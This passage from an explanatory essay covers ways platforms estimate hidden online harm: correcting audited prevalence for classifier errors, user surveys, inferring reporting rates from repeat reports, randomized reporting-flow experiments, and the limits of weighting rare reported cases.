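In this formula, f is the share of harmless items the model wrongly flags and r is the share of violations it finds. The example gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, which is the correct prevalence. However, estimating such a small f requires checking many harmless items, since the model would wrongly flag only about ten in 10,000. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when f reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

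A model can also be worse at recognising one kind of harm than another. Suppose it finds nearly all the insults but only half the coercive messages. The audit would then put the number of coercive messages at 5,000 instead of 10,000, and the propensity at 0.005 instead of 0.0025. Dividing the score of 0.00125 by 0.005 gives 0.25, half the true probability. To prevent this, the company has to measure the model's errors separately for each kind of harm, using items from the random sample, because a hand-picked test set could leave out the same subtle cases that the model misses.

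Measured prevalence can also change when labellers get new instructions. It rose for several kinds of content in the third quarter of 2025, including bullying on Facebook, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. In the next quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains this apparent increase in the same way.

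In that March 2026 update, Meta also announced that its next reports would reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be correct, but a new way of labelling the sample could explain part of the fall. Labelling one sample by both the old and the new method would separate the two effects.

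Xu and O'Sullivan (2026) report in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* that labelling, even with a language model, is too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of every experiment. Pinterest's cheaper method uses a labelled sample to estimate how much harm each range of risk scores represents, then applies those estimates to the scores of all the content people saw. The estimates could be wrong if an experiment changed the mix of harms. For example, a score of 0.01 might mean a 20% risk on average but a much higher risk for coercion, so an experiment that increased coercion would look safer than it was.

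### Asking users what happened to them

Surveys can cover private messages without anyone having to read them, and they capture harm that no content rule covers. An audit under Instagram's rules would count the comment telling Béjar's daughter to get back to the kitchen as harmless, but she could describe it in a survey. Béjar told Zuckerberg that the company didn't know how much of the content that people experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules. Measuring that share would take both a survey and an audit.

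For each kind of harm, a survey can estimate the share of incidents that people report. The company's records provide the share of reports that reviewers confirm, though specialists must recheck some rejected reports to learn how many were harmful. Multiplying the two rates gives the propensity.

People forget incidents, or remember older ones as recent. Instagram's survey option for experiences more than seven days old reduces the second error but doesn't help with forgetting. A company can avoid relying on users' memory of whether they reported an incident. Instagram planned to match survey answers with logged data such as country and time spent in the app, and it could match them with reports in the same way. It would still rely on users' memory of the harm itself, and would miss harm that they welcomed or didn't notice, such as a scam that hasn't yet cost them anything.

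Only 67.5% of the people who started Instagram's survey finished it, and the questions about harm came before those about what people did in response. If people who abandon surveys are also more likely to abandon reporting forms, the survey overstates how often people report. For example, if finishers had reported 2% of incidents and the others 0.5%, the true rate would be about 1.5%, but the survey would show 2%. People whom abuse had already driven off Instagram could not answer the survey.

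A survey also doesn't give engineers the examples they need to train a classifier, even if it shows that reports miss 99.5% of coercion and the company therefore knows it needs more.

### Comparing repeated reports of the same incident

Several people may report the same fallen tree in a city street. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use these repeat reports to estimate how quickly people report such problems, without needing to know how many problems there are. Once the first report shows that a tree has fallen, the number of further reports shows how readily people report it.

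For each incident, the researchers start counting just after the first report. They stop when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum such as 100 days. The estimated reporting rate is

rate = total further reports / total time spent counting

If 100 fallen trees each wait ten days for an inspection and receive 50 further reports in total, the rate is 50 / 1,000, or 0.05 reports per tree per day. On average, it would take 1 / 0.05 = 20 days for someone to report a tree like these.

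The method assumes that people report independently of one another and at a steady rate while the problem lasts, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The stopping time may depend on the reports so far, so a city can send an inspector sooner after three calls. It must not depend on later reports, because a researcher who always stopped just before the second report would count zero reports after the first.

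Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. They removed repeat reports by the same caller from the New York data. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, and some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. For a typical hazardous tree, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. In New York, areas with higher incomes and more white residents tended to report faster, but some demographic patterns differed in Chicago.

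A simple count of incidents would have been misleading, because areas where people reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. The researchers also checked their estimates using storms, since they knew roughly when those trees had fallen. The comparisons between areas are probably more reliable than the estimated delays in days. To fit the data, the model had to treat about two-thirds of New York incidents as ones that would attract no further reports, whatever the reporting rate. The delays are calculated from the rate alone, so they could be too short if many problems have only one person willing to report them.

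The method could work for public posts if a platform counted views instead of days. Suppose that, after their first reports, a group of abusive posts received another 50,000 views and 100 further reports. The rate is two reports per 1,000 views. The chance that somebody reports a similar post with v views is then

P(at least one report) = 1 − e^(−0.002v)

This gives 86% for a post with 1,000 views and 18% for one with 100. Organised mass reporting, or friends asking each other to flag a post, would break the assumption that reports are independent, so the platform would first have to merge linked reports.

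The method doesn't work for a private message that only one person sees, because nobody else can report it after she does. With no further reports to count, the formula would give a rate of zero whether 1% or 90% of recipients report such messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat.

A company could partly get around this by treating each sender as a single incident that many recipients can report. In Instagram's survey, 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances came from people the recipient didn't know, and some of those senders probably contact many strangers. If such accounts messaged another 10,000 people after first being reported, and 50 of those people reported them, the reporting rate would be 0.5%. Nobody appears to have tested this adaptation on a platform. It also can't measure abuse by a former partner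 who threatens only one person.

### Giving users different reporting flows

If a company randomly assigns users to different reporting flows, each group should encounter about the same amount of harm, so any large difference in confirmed reports comes from the flow. If an easier flow produces twice as many confirmed reports of insults than the old one and four times as many of coercion, the old flow was suppressing reports of coercion more than reports of insults. The company can learn this without knowing how much of either occurred.

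The experiment shows the ratio between propensities but not their level. Since no propensity can exceed 1, a fourfold increase proves only that the old propensity for coercion was at most 0.25. In the example it was 0.0025, one hundredth of that. A company therefore also needs an audit or a survey to learn how much harm both flows miss.

Facebook ran a large experiment of this kind from September to December 2012. According to slides in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, the company randomly assigned 402,269 reporters aged 13 and 14 to an old or new reporting flow. The new flow took 19 seconds instead of 15, and 80% of reporters completed it, compared with 77% for the old one. With so many participants, the three-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

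The difference in the 2012 test is far smaller than the rise in completion from 11% to 82% between earlier and later versions of Facebook's flow. The two comparisons may use different versions or count completion differently. Only the 2012 test assigned people at random, so it is the better guide to what a redesign can achieve. It supports the claim that a longer form needn't lower completion, but not the idea that redesigning the questions will multiply completed reports.

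Everyone in that test had already opened the form, but many children didn't know the reporting system existed, according to the slides. To measure the reports lost earlier, a company has to vary what people see before they open the form, as Ofcom's trial did with the flag and the prompt.

Users of either reporting flow can see and report the same public post, so the company should compare reports per viewer in each group rather than the number of posts reported. For private messages, it can compare the groups' confirmed messages directly. In both cases, reviewers shouldn't know which flow a report came from, because their expectations could influence the result.

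### Where weighting fails

Even when the company has the right propensity, a correction based on very few cases is unreliable. Each of the 25 recorded cases of coercion has a weight of 400. By chance alone, the company could easily have recorded 17 or 35 cases, which would put the estimated total at 6,800 or 14,000. The 320 insults have weights of about 31, so chance affects their estimated total much less. If a reviewer mistakenly confirms one consensual game as coercion, that adds 400 cases to the estimate that never happened.

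Weighting doesn't make the examples more varied either. If ten of the 25 messages came from the same man, the classifier would treat his favourite phrases as typical of 4,000 messages. Engineers can limit this problem by capping the weights, but a cap brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 100, the corrected score for apparently coercive messages would be 0.125 instead of 0.5.

An average propensity can also hide the fact that a whole group of messages is missing from the data. Suppose strangers sent half of the 10,000 coercive messages and former partners sent the rest. Recipients' reports produce records of 0.5% of the strangers' messages and none of the former partners'. The average propensity is still 0.0025, and the weighted total is still 10,000. But all 25 examples come from strangers, so the classifier learns nothing directly about how former partners write.

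Weighting cannot recover messages from former partners, because their propensity is zero and there are no recorded cases to weight. The company has to collect examples another way, such as by adding a missing category to the form or asking a random sample of recipients whether they would share messages that frightened them.
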